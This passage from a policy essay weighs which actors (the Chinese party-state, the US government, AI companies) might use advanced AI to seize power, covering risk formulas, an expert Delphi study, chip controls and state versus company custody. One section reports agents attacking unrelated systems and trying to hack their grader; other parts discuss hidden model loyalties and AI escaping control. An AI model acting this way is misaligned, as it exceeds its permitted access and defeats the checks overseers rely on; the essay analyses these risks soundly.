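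The order at the bottom is even less certain. If the host's chance of access were 0.07 instead of 0.05, its risk would be slightly higher than the company's. With numbers like these, Amodei's ranking of third and fourth place would depend on a difference of two percentage points, which nobody can measure.

The errors in these numbers also multiply. If each number behind the top two scores is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio between the scores would typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. The ratio itself is only 3.6, so there would be roughly one chance in four that the true order is reversed. This calculation is crude, since a chance of 0.8 cannot double, but it suggests that only very large differences between actors' scores are informative.

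### Total harm and added harm

The harm column could measure total harm, which is everything people would suffer under the resulting regime, or added harm, which is only what they would suffer because of AI. The two are almost the same when a leader uses AI to end a healthy democracy, but they can be very different in an existing dictatorship, where people would have had no free elections or independent courts anyway.

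In the invented example, suppose 40 of the top state's 100 points of harm fall on its own people and 60 on foreigners. Suppose also that its own people would have suffered 30 of the 40 without AI. AI then adds 70 points of harm, and the risk falls from 10 to 7.

This discount can become very small if AI makes the dictatorship last longer. If a regime would otherwise have fallen after 30 years, and AI keeps it in place for 300, then AI adds nine-tenths of the harm, even if daily life never gets worse.

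How long such a regime would last is therefore among the most important and most speculative inputs. Rose Hadshar pointed out to 80,000 Hours that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, whereas a single global power would have no rivals. If several powers survived, AI systems might enforce a permanent deal that divided the world's resources between them. She is generally sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, but thinks even ten years of extreme power concentration would be bad enough to worry about. Stead and Hobbs add that values built into AI systems could outlive the leader who chose them, and that a society might come to depend too heavily on those systems to remove them.

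Total harm is the right measure of how terrible a regime would be to live under, but added harm is more useful for deciding what to do about AI, because AI policy can prevent only the harm that AI adds. An assessor should also score seizing power separately from entrenching it. A ruling party that only wants to stay in office is almost certain to use AI to do so, and much of what it does will look like ordinary administration.

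### Chip counts, base rates and indices

Access is the easiest factor to measure, because companies have to buy chips and install them somewhere, but the figures conflict. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI gives 71% for those three plus Meta and Oracle. Together, these figures would leave no more than about 4% for Meta and Oracle, yet Epoch AI's figures also imply that Meta's AI laboratory alone was using about 6%. Meta may rent some of its chips, and "control" may not mean ownership, but an assessor would have to settle such questions before using either number.

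Chip counts also don't show how good unreleased models are, who inside a company is allowed to use them, or how many chips an actor will need in future. *Extreme power concentration* raises the possibility that progress will depend less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computing power while they run. That could allow many more companies to reach the frontier.

Base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, help somewhat in estimating the chance of success. The example assigns both governments a 0.5 chance, which matches the success rate of coup attempts since 1950, but people who attempt a coup usually think they have a decent chance.

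The historical record is less useful for estimating attempts. Historians can count the leaders who tried to overthrow a constitution, but the formula must also include those who would have tried if they had had better means. Counting only past attempts probably understates the total, perhaps badly.

Governance indices such as V-Dem's measure the limits on a government, which affect both its willingness to attempt a takeover and its chance of success. But nobody knows how to convert the recent fall in V-Dem's score for American legislative constraints into a probability of takeover. AI companies also have no comparable index, so an assessor comparing a company with a government has years of ratings for the government but must mostly guess about the company.

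Forecasts usually give probabilities for a final outcome, such as the number of large economies that will be authoritarian by 2040, rather than for the separate steps that lead to it. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry describe current methods of assessing the malicious use of AI as fragmented, and say it is often unclear whether people are misjudging its likelihood and severity.

### What 272 experts estimated

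Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts estimated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

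On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and an 11% chance with pragmatic efforts. Their estimate for competition between AI developers and states fell more, from 17% to 7%. One participant thought the risk from power centralisation would be especially hard to reduce because the organisations building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

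Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel, whatever their specialities, to name their three main concerns for the period. Power centralisation appeared in 23.5% of the answers, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% is for a category that included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power, so it is not the chance of a coup or a dictatorship. One expert justified a high rating for severe harm by describing how large AI companies might drive start-ups out of the market, which is mostly a problem for competition law.

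The definition of catastrophe was also broad. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or amounted to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An expert rating unemployment pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 being out of work for a year would meet the financial threshold, even if society were otherwise flourishing. Yet the scale put the collapse of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover one level lower, under "severe". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across different kinds of harm.

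This makes the panel's 18% chance within five years hard to compare with Davidson's 10% within thirty. Davidson was estimating the chance of a coup, and many of the outcomes the panel could count don't involve one.

The experts in the study rated seven types of actor on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it, but not on how dangerous they are. For most risks, they gave the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a group that combines governments, regulators and standards bodies. This group would include both the Chinese government and a European standards body. A single responsibility rating covered how much an actor contributes to the harm and how able and obliged it is to prevent it. A high rating could therefore mean that an actor is dangerous or that it is best placed to prevent the harm.

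Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed particularly widely about power centralisation, which has no historical base rate. Of those who gave a region, 17 came from Asia and 167 from North America or Europe, so this panel would have been poorly suited to comparing China with the United States.

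### Martin's scores for fictional takeovers

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) comes closer to scoring individual actors. Samuel Martin wrote the report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering in the future. He describes fictional disasters, most of which begin ten to twenty years from now in a world that AI has already changed a great deal, and scores each from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity. A severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe, in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. Martin says the scores come from initial intuition, not rigorous analysis.

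Six of the scenarios involve somebody gaining excessive power:

| Scenario | Who gains power | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | China, by conquering the world | 2 | 6 |
| Silent Strings | A coalition allied with the CCP, mainly through trade and propaganda | 3 | 5 |
| Freedom in Security | Western governments, in response to terrorism and dangerous AI | 3 | 4 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | An AI company with a secret superintelligent system | 3 | 4 |
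| Let Them Eat Cake | The owners of automated industries | 6 | 4 |
| Unchallengeable Monopoly | An AI company that dominates its market | 6 | 3 |

Martin considers global totalitarianism fairly unlikely because totalitarian states have been rare in history and a worldwide takeover would usually require AI to give them an extreme advantage over other systems. He had seen no good evidence that it would. He finds a mild increase in authoritarianism more plausible, but does not regard that as an existential threat.

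Martin's reasons correspond quite well to the four factors. In "2084", China would have to overtake the United States in AI, become totalitarian (which Martin does not think it is now), decide to conquer the world and be confident of winning a nuclear war. He thinks the least plausible step is that China would turn to conquest and completely succeed. In "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", the company has all the access it needs, and the main uncertainty is whether it would be willing to act. The Western governments in "Freedom in Security" already have the best AI, but they would have to overcome courts, interest groups and public opinion.

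Martin doesn't multiply the two scores, and it would be a mistake to do so. The Chinese conquest would get 12 and the company monopoly 18, which would reverse Amodei's order, but a plausibility of 6 might mean three times as likely as a plausibility of 2, or a hundred times. The scores also apply to scenarios, not actors. China conquers the world in one scenario, supports a totalitarian movement in another and fights a devastating war over Taiwan in a third, so a score for China would have to combine these with any others that Martin didn't describe.

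The low rating for totalitarianism is also weak evidence against putting the CCP first, because Martin scored the chance of rule over most or all of humanity. None of his six scenarios covers a party that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove at home but leaves its neighbours alone. Amodei's ranking does include that danger.

### What the formula cannot settle

Nobody has yet used advanced AI to take over a state, but this short record cannot rule out a very high risk, though it cannot support one either. Suppose that five actors had each had sufficient access for a year, and that each had an independent 45% chance of carrying out a takeover in that time. There would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no takeovers.

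The formula also treats each actor separately, but their chances depend on one another. A democracy that fears a Chinese lead may build an automated army, which would make it easier for a later president to take over. A company and its government often have access to the same systems, so the 0.6 and 0.7 in the example overlap. Only one actor at a time can have a decisive strategic advantage, and an actor that used it to take over the world would prevent others from doing so. Adding up the actors' risks would therefore not give the total risk.

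Some dangers come from the relationship between two actors. Martin considers war the greatest threat from the misuse of AI, partly because it is clear how war could lead to destruction on a huge scale. Two governments could start such a war without either trying to rule the world, so a ranking of would-be rulers might miss this danger.

Whoever chooses the numbers can also bias the scores. A company that wants a low score need only persuade people that its leaders would almost never make an attempt, which outsiders can't check. The company in the example also scores lower because its chance of success is set at only 0.2. If a company could abuse AI as easily as a government, as Amodei suggested in September, that chance should be 0.5, which would raise the company's risk from 0.48 to 1.2. If its leaders were also as likely to make an attempt as the democratic government, its risk would reach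 2.4, close to the government's 2.8.

People outside the AI companies have interests and assumptions too. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results. Martin wanted to help "safety-aware" AI companies decide which rivals they should be most concerned about beating, which assumes some companies are safer than others.

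### When blocking one actor helps another

Ranking actors is mainly useful for deciding whom to restrain, but restraining one actor can strengthen another. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this problem is clearest with measures against particular kinds of power grab. Some of these measures may only shift the likelihood of a takeover from one actor to another.

Her first example is auditing AI models for secret loyalties, which could prevent company leaders from staging a coup. But a well-intentioned company might have hidden a loyalty in its models so that it could disable them if the government tried to use them to seize power, and an audit would remove that check. Similarly, government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to plot in secret but easier for officials to abuse their own position.

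In the worked example, suppose that stricter oversight halves the company's risk, from 0.48 to 0.24, but raises the democratic government's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.55. The government's risk then rises by a tenth, from 2.8 to 3.08. This increase of 0.28 is larger than the company's decrease of 0.24 because the government's risk was higher to begin with. An assessor who looked only at the company would miss the increase and judge the policy a success.

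Hadshar's worry about oversight seems stronger than her worry about audits. If a company secretly gave itself the power to switch off a government's AI, nobody else could tell whether it was protecting democracy or preparing a coup. The company and the legislature could instead agree openly on a way to disable the systems, and an audit would not remove it. The effect of oversight depends largely on who does it. Inspectors who answer only to the president would shift more power to the president than inspectors who also report to the legislature and the courts would.

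Hadshar leans towards measures that would help against many actors at once, especially those that help people understand what is going on. Qureshi, who interviewed her, lists AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, transparency about the deals that companies and governments make, and wider access to computing power. Even these could backfire, since a tool that helps people coordinate would also help those plotting a takeover. But opponents of a takeover usually outnumber the plotters and find it harder to organise, so they would probably gain more.

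She does not think the problem is hopeless, and compares it to the drafting of the American constitution, where each check on power raised the question of what would control that check. *Extreme power concentration* is more cautious about acting now, and suggests that most people should keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly for now, because badly executed plans could backfire.

### What a better assessment would publish

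A better assessment would give readers enough detail to change the numbers and see what happens to the order. It would publish:

- the exact office or group in question (not just "China" or "democracies"), the period, and what counts as sufficient access, an attempt and success;
- a range for each factor, the evidence behind it, and a warning wherever the same evidence affects more than one factor;
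- separate figures for total and added harm, both at home and abroad;
- the smallest plausible changes that would reverse the order;
- the assessors' employers, funders and investments;
- the likely effect of each proposed measure on every actor, including those it does not target.

The Delphi study already does some of this. Saeri and colleagues published their data, the experts' reasons and the full spread of their estimates, so anyone can see that the 18% is an average of very different views. They did not ask about the separate steps leading to a takeover, but a similar panel could estimate these for a short list of offices. It would need more experts on coups, Chinese politics and how armies work, and more people from outside North America and Europe.

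The panel could also estimate the chance of events that might happen within a year or two, such as a particular government using armed drones in domestic policing or a company restricting its strongest model to fewer than a hundred employees. The outcomes would show which experts deserve more trust on the longer-term questions and provide early evidence about access and willingness. The assessors would have to revise their scores regularly, since a single election or a change in export rules could put a different actor first.

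## Would a Chinese or an American lead be more dangerous?

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first, and much of the policy he draws from his ranking aims to keep China behind the United States in AI. Whether that makes sense depends on which danger people have in mind, and they don't always keep to one. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter described people who switch reasons with their audience. They would say in one setting that a Chinese lead makes it likelier that humans lose control of AI, and in another that Chinese values would produce a worse future. Four questions need separate answers:

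- How badly would the leading government treat its own people?
- Would it dominate other countries?
- How good would the long-run future be if that government shaped it?
- How likely is it to lose control of its own AI?

The answer also depends on what "lead" means, since hardly anyone gets to choose between American AI and Chinese AI. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, another LessWrong discussion, thought the realistic choice was between a China that is 6 to 12 months behind and one that is 3 to 6 months behind. A reason to fear the CCP therefore matters for policy only if the size of the gap affects how much harm is done.

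### The leader's own people

China does much worse on the first question. It has one party, no independent courts and a surveillance system that already uses AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI may end the party's dependence on human enforcers. American democracy has weakened, but Americans can still vote their government out.

However, the danger of repression inside China depends very little on which country is ahead. A government can watch its own citizens without having the best model, as the example of the Gulf states suggested. On the same rough assumptions, processing 20,000 words a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people would take about 43,000 chips. China has perhaps 1.6 million, measured in Nvidia H100s, so this would use less than 3% of them. Ten times as much analysis would use more than a quarter, which is a lot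 but still possible.

Some people think ordinary Chinese citizens would get a larger share of the wealth AI creates than ordinary Americans would. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that American productivity growth has mostly enriched the wealthy, while the CCP keeps its capitalists under control. The Chinese government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from dismissal when AI takes over their jobs. Another commenter replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and would rather revive the economy by funding industry than by helping consumers. If AI put most Americans out of work, they could elect a government that taxed AI's owners, while Chinese citizens could only hope that the party chose to do so. That reply seems right as long as American elections work.

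### Other countries

The size of the lead matters most for the second question, because a government can dominate others only if it is well ahead of them. Defenders of China point to the American wars that Current Affairs listed. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. They also mention the sanctions that the Trump administration imposed on officials of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert who criticised Israel. AI could let a government automatically sanction thousands of critics, wherever they lived. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both stood by Israel as protest abroad grew, so American policy does not depend only on who is president.

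China's record is less reassuring than it looks, because for most of the period it covers, China lacked the means to fight far from home. Closer to home, it threatens to take Taiwan by force, and it has dismantled freedoms in Hong Kong that it had promised by treaty to preserve until 2047. The United States, by contrast, was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not use its monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union. This is modest evidence of restraint, since the country had few bombs for most of those years and its public was tired of war.

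The restraint also came from particular people. Amodei writes of democracies leading in AI, but critics of the usual view find it naive to assume that "democracy" would be in charge. If the decisive lead arrived during one president's term, that president would give the orders. The critics add that anyone who becomes president or heads the CCP must have wanted power very badly. Unlike Xi, an American president would still face courts, a legislature, a free press and an election. So an American lead looks less dangerous to other countries while those checks hold, but might be about as dangerous as a Chinese one if they failed.

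People in other countries have reason to worry about both China and the United States. Both have a negative net approval rating worldwide in Gallup's polling. Because the United States is ahead in AI, American domination is currently more likely, even if Chinese domination would be worse.

### A future shaped by the leader

The third question arises only if AI lets today's powers set the direction of civilisation for a very long time. The case for preferring the United States is about moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, usually because people were free to defend unpopular ideas. A party with an official ideology would probably stop this process early. Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage, has become a liberal democracy, so the obstacle seems to be the party's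 system of government, not Chinese culture.

People who accept this argument can concede that a central planner with advanced AI might avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, and that a party nobody could overthrow might tolerate more private freedom, although the evidence for that is weak. They can also concede that most people might live fairly well, and that even the persecution of minorities would directly affect only a small share of a future population in the trillions, partly because the party might have forced those minorities to assimilate. On this view, the main loss would be the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one.

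That difference is enormous to someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. It matters much less to someone who doubts that any government can fix values permanently, or who thinks we owe more to the people in Xinjiang now than to people who might one day live in other galaxies.

The argument also assumes that American pluralism would survive. If copies of a single AI system ran most of the economy, they would all share the same values, and markets and elections might no longer produce much variety. Chinese models are also trained on the American tradition of writing about rights, which a commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* hoped American models would absorb. Zilan Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so companies in both countries begin by training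 on much the same, mostly Western, internet. The models' political differences come largely from later training, which whoever controls a model can change.

Even a healthy democracy might not last as long as this question requires. If each four-year term carried a 1% chance that the president would permanently end democracy, the chance of this happening within 400 years would be about 63%. A dictatorship that AI had made impossible to remove would have no comparable chance of becoming free. Starting from a democracy is therefore better, but a democracy that put its AI under one person's command would lose most of that advantage.

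### Losing control of AI

An AI system that escaped human control would threaten everyone, whatever its owners intended. The evidence on which country would be more careful is mixed.

Anthropic reports that only three of China's 13 top AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek's R1-0528, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and chose these figures, which mostly concern users misusing a model rather than a model disobeying everyone. But a company that neglects misuse is probably not doing well on disobedience, which is the harder problem.

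China's secrecy is also a concern. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who noticed that a Chinese model was deceiving its developers might expect similar treatment for reporting it. Employees of American AI companies have resigned in protest and talked to journalists.

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese leadership, made the best-known argument for the other side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argued that a party obsessed with staying in power would see an uncontrolled AI as a rival. The party could put officials in every important company and agency to watch for such an AI, and would shut it down sooner than an American government would. The argument is stronger the more power-hungry the party is, so it does not require trusting the party.

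Some evidence supports Shih. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public, days before what would have been the largest flotation in history, so they clearly can halt something popular and profitable. Chinese official documents also discuss the danger openly. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain always under human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, warns that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, joined Chinese and Western colleagues in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

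Shih's argument addresses only the fourth question, and it makes the answer to the first look worse, because a party this anxious about control would want AI that obeyed it completely. The argument also depends on bad news reaching the party's leaders. An official posted to an AI company might ignore a problem rather than report it and be blamed for delaying a national priority.

The American record is not very reassuring either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry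 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The United States has far more people working on the problem, but they have not persuaded the president.

A more practical argument for an American lead is that it could be wide enough to let companies stop and fix problems. The US is ahead now, so if China overtook it, the gap would probably be narrow and both countries would race. One commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* considered this a bigger reason to support the US than any difference between the two governments. Another attributed about two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI taking over, and the rest to a worse future without a takeover. This argument for an American lead is a good one, but only if the leader uses the extra time to fix problems.

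### How far ahead is the United States?

The most useful estimates of the gap compare when each country's models reached the same level. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). That figure is based on public release dates, and ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

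Test scores can give a very different impression. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. On the LiveBench test, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the same figure prominently in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reporting the 3% gap. But a two-point difference in scores doesn't show how long China would need to catch up, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

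By late November the gap looked larger. On an index that combines many tests, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recent change to the index's methods had slightly hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware wrote that China's lag could grow to nine months.

China would be further behind if it had to rely on its own chips and discoveries. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies also save money by copying methods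 that American companies have already shown to work, and by waiting for expensive training data to get cheaper.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which is one reason some people expect it to catch up, but Qian points out that electricity can't replace missing chips. She also doubts that Chinese researchers are going home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

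A lead of seven to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate. At the current pace, that is probably too short for either country to dominate the other, but it would matter far more if AI sped up research.

### From the ranking to chip controls

Amodei considers chips the biggest bottleneck to building powerful AI. In January he concluded that refusing to sell chips, chip-making machines or data centres to the CCP may be the most important step democracies can take. Some American officials and companies argue that selling chips keeps the world dependent on American technology. Amodei compared selling them for that reason to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

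The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June would control chips, and its members would also defend one another with AI, share intelligence, produce drones together and agree on common safety tests. They would help spread AI's economic benefits among themselves, for instance by approving new medicines jointly. Membership would become more attractive and staying outside a greater disadvantage until, ideally, the whole world had joined. Anthropic set a target of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028, which it hopes to reach by closing loopholes in the chip rules and stopping distillation.

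The ranking does not justify these policies by itself. Someone could agree that the CCP is the most dangerous custodian and still oppose chip controls because they thought the controls would fail or make another danger worse. Judged by the four questions, controls would do little for people in China, whose government has enough chips to watch them. The controls would make Chinese domination of other countries less likely and American domination more likely. They could also allow more time for safety work.

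A coalition might reduce the danger from the United States if its other members had real influence. They have bargaining power, since a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. But allies that depended on Washington for their AI and defence might find it hard to refuse a president who wanted to misuse the lead.

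Anthropic has a large commercial interest in these policies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the commercial AI race and has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. This is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, particularly on how well export controls work. Anthropic writes that those in China who call the controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who probably want to influence Washington. But the analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence also thought DeepSeek's progress raised doubts about the controls.

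### American chip policy now

American policy has been less consistent than Amodei would like. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is about a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, but by June 2026 Beijing was rejecting the chips to support its own industry. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were getting American computing power through smuggling and by renting it abroad.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at those routes. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies based in China, Russia and about 20 other countries more than a certain amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence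 and must check who ultimately owns their customers. The rule also formally cancels a Biden administration rule that would have controlled chip exports to most of the world but was never enforced.

The politics behind the rule suggest it may not last. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it after the treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of holding up stricter controls. Trump, who was due at a summit in China the same week, defended the commerce secretary, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China.

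The controls are having some effect. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, which may make China less dependent on American technology in the long run. But Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

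### Does trying to stay ahead speed up the race?

Critics object that a country determined to stay ahead will never slow down, however dangerous its AI becomes. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei answered that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, and nothing would stop them. A clear lead, he argued, would give the country in front some room to slow down.

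The United States has had a lead ever since, and its companies have sped up. By September 2026 Amodei thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that it was time to slow down. He also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, so they should make it as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation. Anthropic did give a figure of 12 to 24 months, but as a goal, and it did not promise to slow down on reaching it.

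Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than Amodei assumes. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies depend so much on following American ones that they would slow down too. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. If 16 times as much computing power, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies could then give up half the computing power they use to develop new models and lose about three months of a seven-month lead.

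ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring American companies to test each model for longer before releasing it. This would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy. However, it would not slow progress inside the American companies, and a few people would have exclusive access to the strongest models for longer.

The critics seem right that a policy of staying ahead has so far done nothing to slow the race. But this is a stronger objection to how American leaders have used the lead than to chip controls, since selling China more chips would narrow the gap and strengthen the same excuse for hurrying. A government that wanted the lead for safety could say in advance how many months of that lead it would give up, and what evidence would prompt it to do so.

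### Could it lead to war?

A country that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the leading country cannot credibly promise to behave well once nobody can enforce that promise.

For example, suppose the weaker country values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and that fighting would subtract 20 whether it won or lost. With a 30% chance of winning, war is worth 10 to it. If it expects the leader to dominate it later and values that future at only 5, it does better to attack now. If it could rely on a settlement worth 30, it would wait.

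Chip controls affect what the weaker country can expect from both war and peace. They may reduce its chance of winning a war, and if that chance were 20%, war would be worth nothing in this calculation, so it would not attack. But they also make its future without a war look worse, and a government that expected to lose everything might gamble on a war it would probably lose. Taiwan makes the gamble more tempting, because a war there could cut off American companies' supply of chips. It is hard to say whether a larger American lead makes war more or less likely overall.

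Beijing's view of American intentions matters here as much as the chips do. China's 2023 governance initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and a coalition like Amodei's would look much like that from China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "economic coercion" and said China would take the measures needed to defend its interests, dpa-AFX reports. The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called even Amodei's proposal to slow down an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

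China's leaders have an obvious interest in describing the controls as aggression, but they may also believe it, and the coalition's supporters do write about containing and outcompeting regimes like theirs. The final step in Amodei's plan is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments under limits that each side could verify. This would help with the commitment problem by giving China something better to wait for, but it would also be the hardest step to carry out, because each government would have to let the other check what its most secret data centres were doing.

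## Are governments or companies the safer custodians?

If the United States leads in AI, its government could take control of the strongest systems by combining the work into one national project, or leave them to several competing companies. Currently, companies build and own the models, while the government buys them, tests some before release and can block their sale. Three events in 2026 tested this arrangement: a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, an export order that took two models offline, and voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

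### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to what advanced AI means here, with having several. It considers how hard developers would race, how well they would protect their models from theft, and how much power would end up in one place.

Companies that fear losing to a competitor may neglect safety. A single project would have no Western competitor, but Forethought expects only a modest gain from this. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and a government could instead slow down several companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the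 difference.

The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling the West's chips should lengthen its lead, which would leave more time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large project would also be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. A government that had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

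A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the best security the government has. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and start sooner. Forethought thinks the project's weights would be harder to steal but that spies would try harder. The stronger security would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a very strong motive. The government could also protect several companies, either by providing the security itself or by requiring them to pay for it.

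Forethought is most worried about concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any of several competitors, and no rivals with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everybody else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not five. All this would make it easier to keep exclusive access and hide secret loyalties.

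The government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by banning the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a government can reverse these policies, and Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Competing companies share their technology more reliably, because they have to sell good products to survive.

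Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be worse, because the danger from concentrated power outweighs uncertain gains elsewhere. It is far from confident, and says it could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation would fail to slow racing between companies, or if China would be unable to speed up in response. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone more worried about misalignment would have more reason to accept a single project if it reduced racing.

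Forethought based its argument partly on the view that regulating racing between Western companies was fairly feasible, but in 2026 the heads of several of these companies supported slowing down and Trump refused. This weakens the case for leaving advanced AI to multiple companies, but it does little to strengthen the case for a state project, because Trump would have been in charge of that too.

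Forethought disputes the view that the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project. It argues that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Governments can also get what they need for national security through contracts, without owning the developer.

### The best case for each

The strongest argument for state custody is democratic authority. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over who runs Anthropic or Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made this argument about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, saying that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

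A state also has counterintelligence agencies, which no company can match, and it has no shareholders. It could keep a dangerous model off the market, or stop work for a year, without losing customers to a rival. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, and they may object to either decision.

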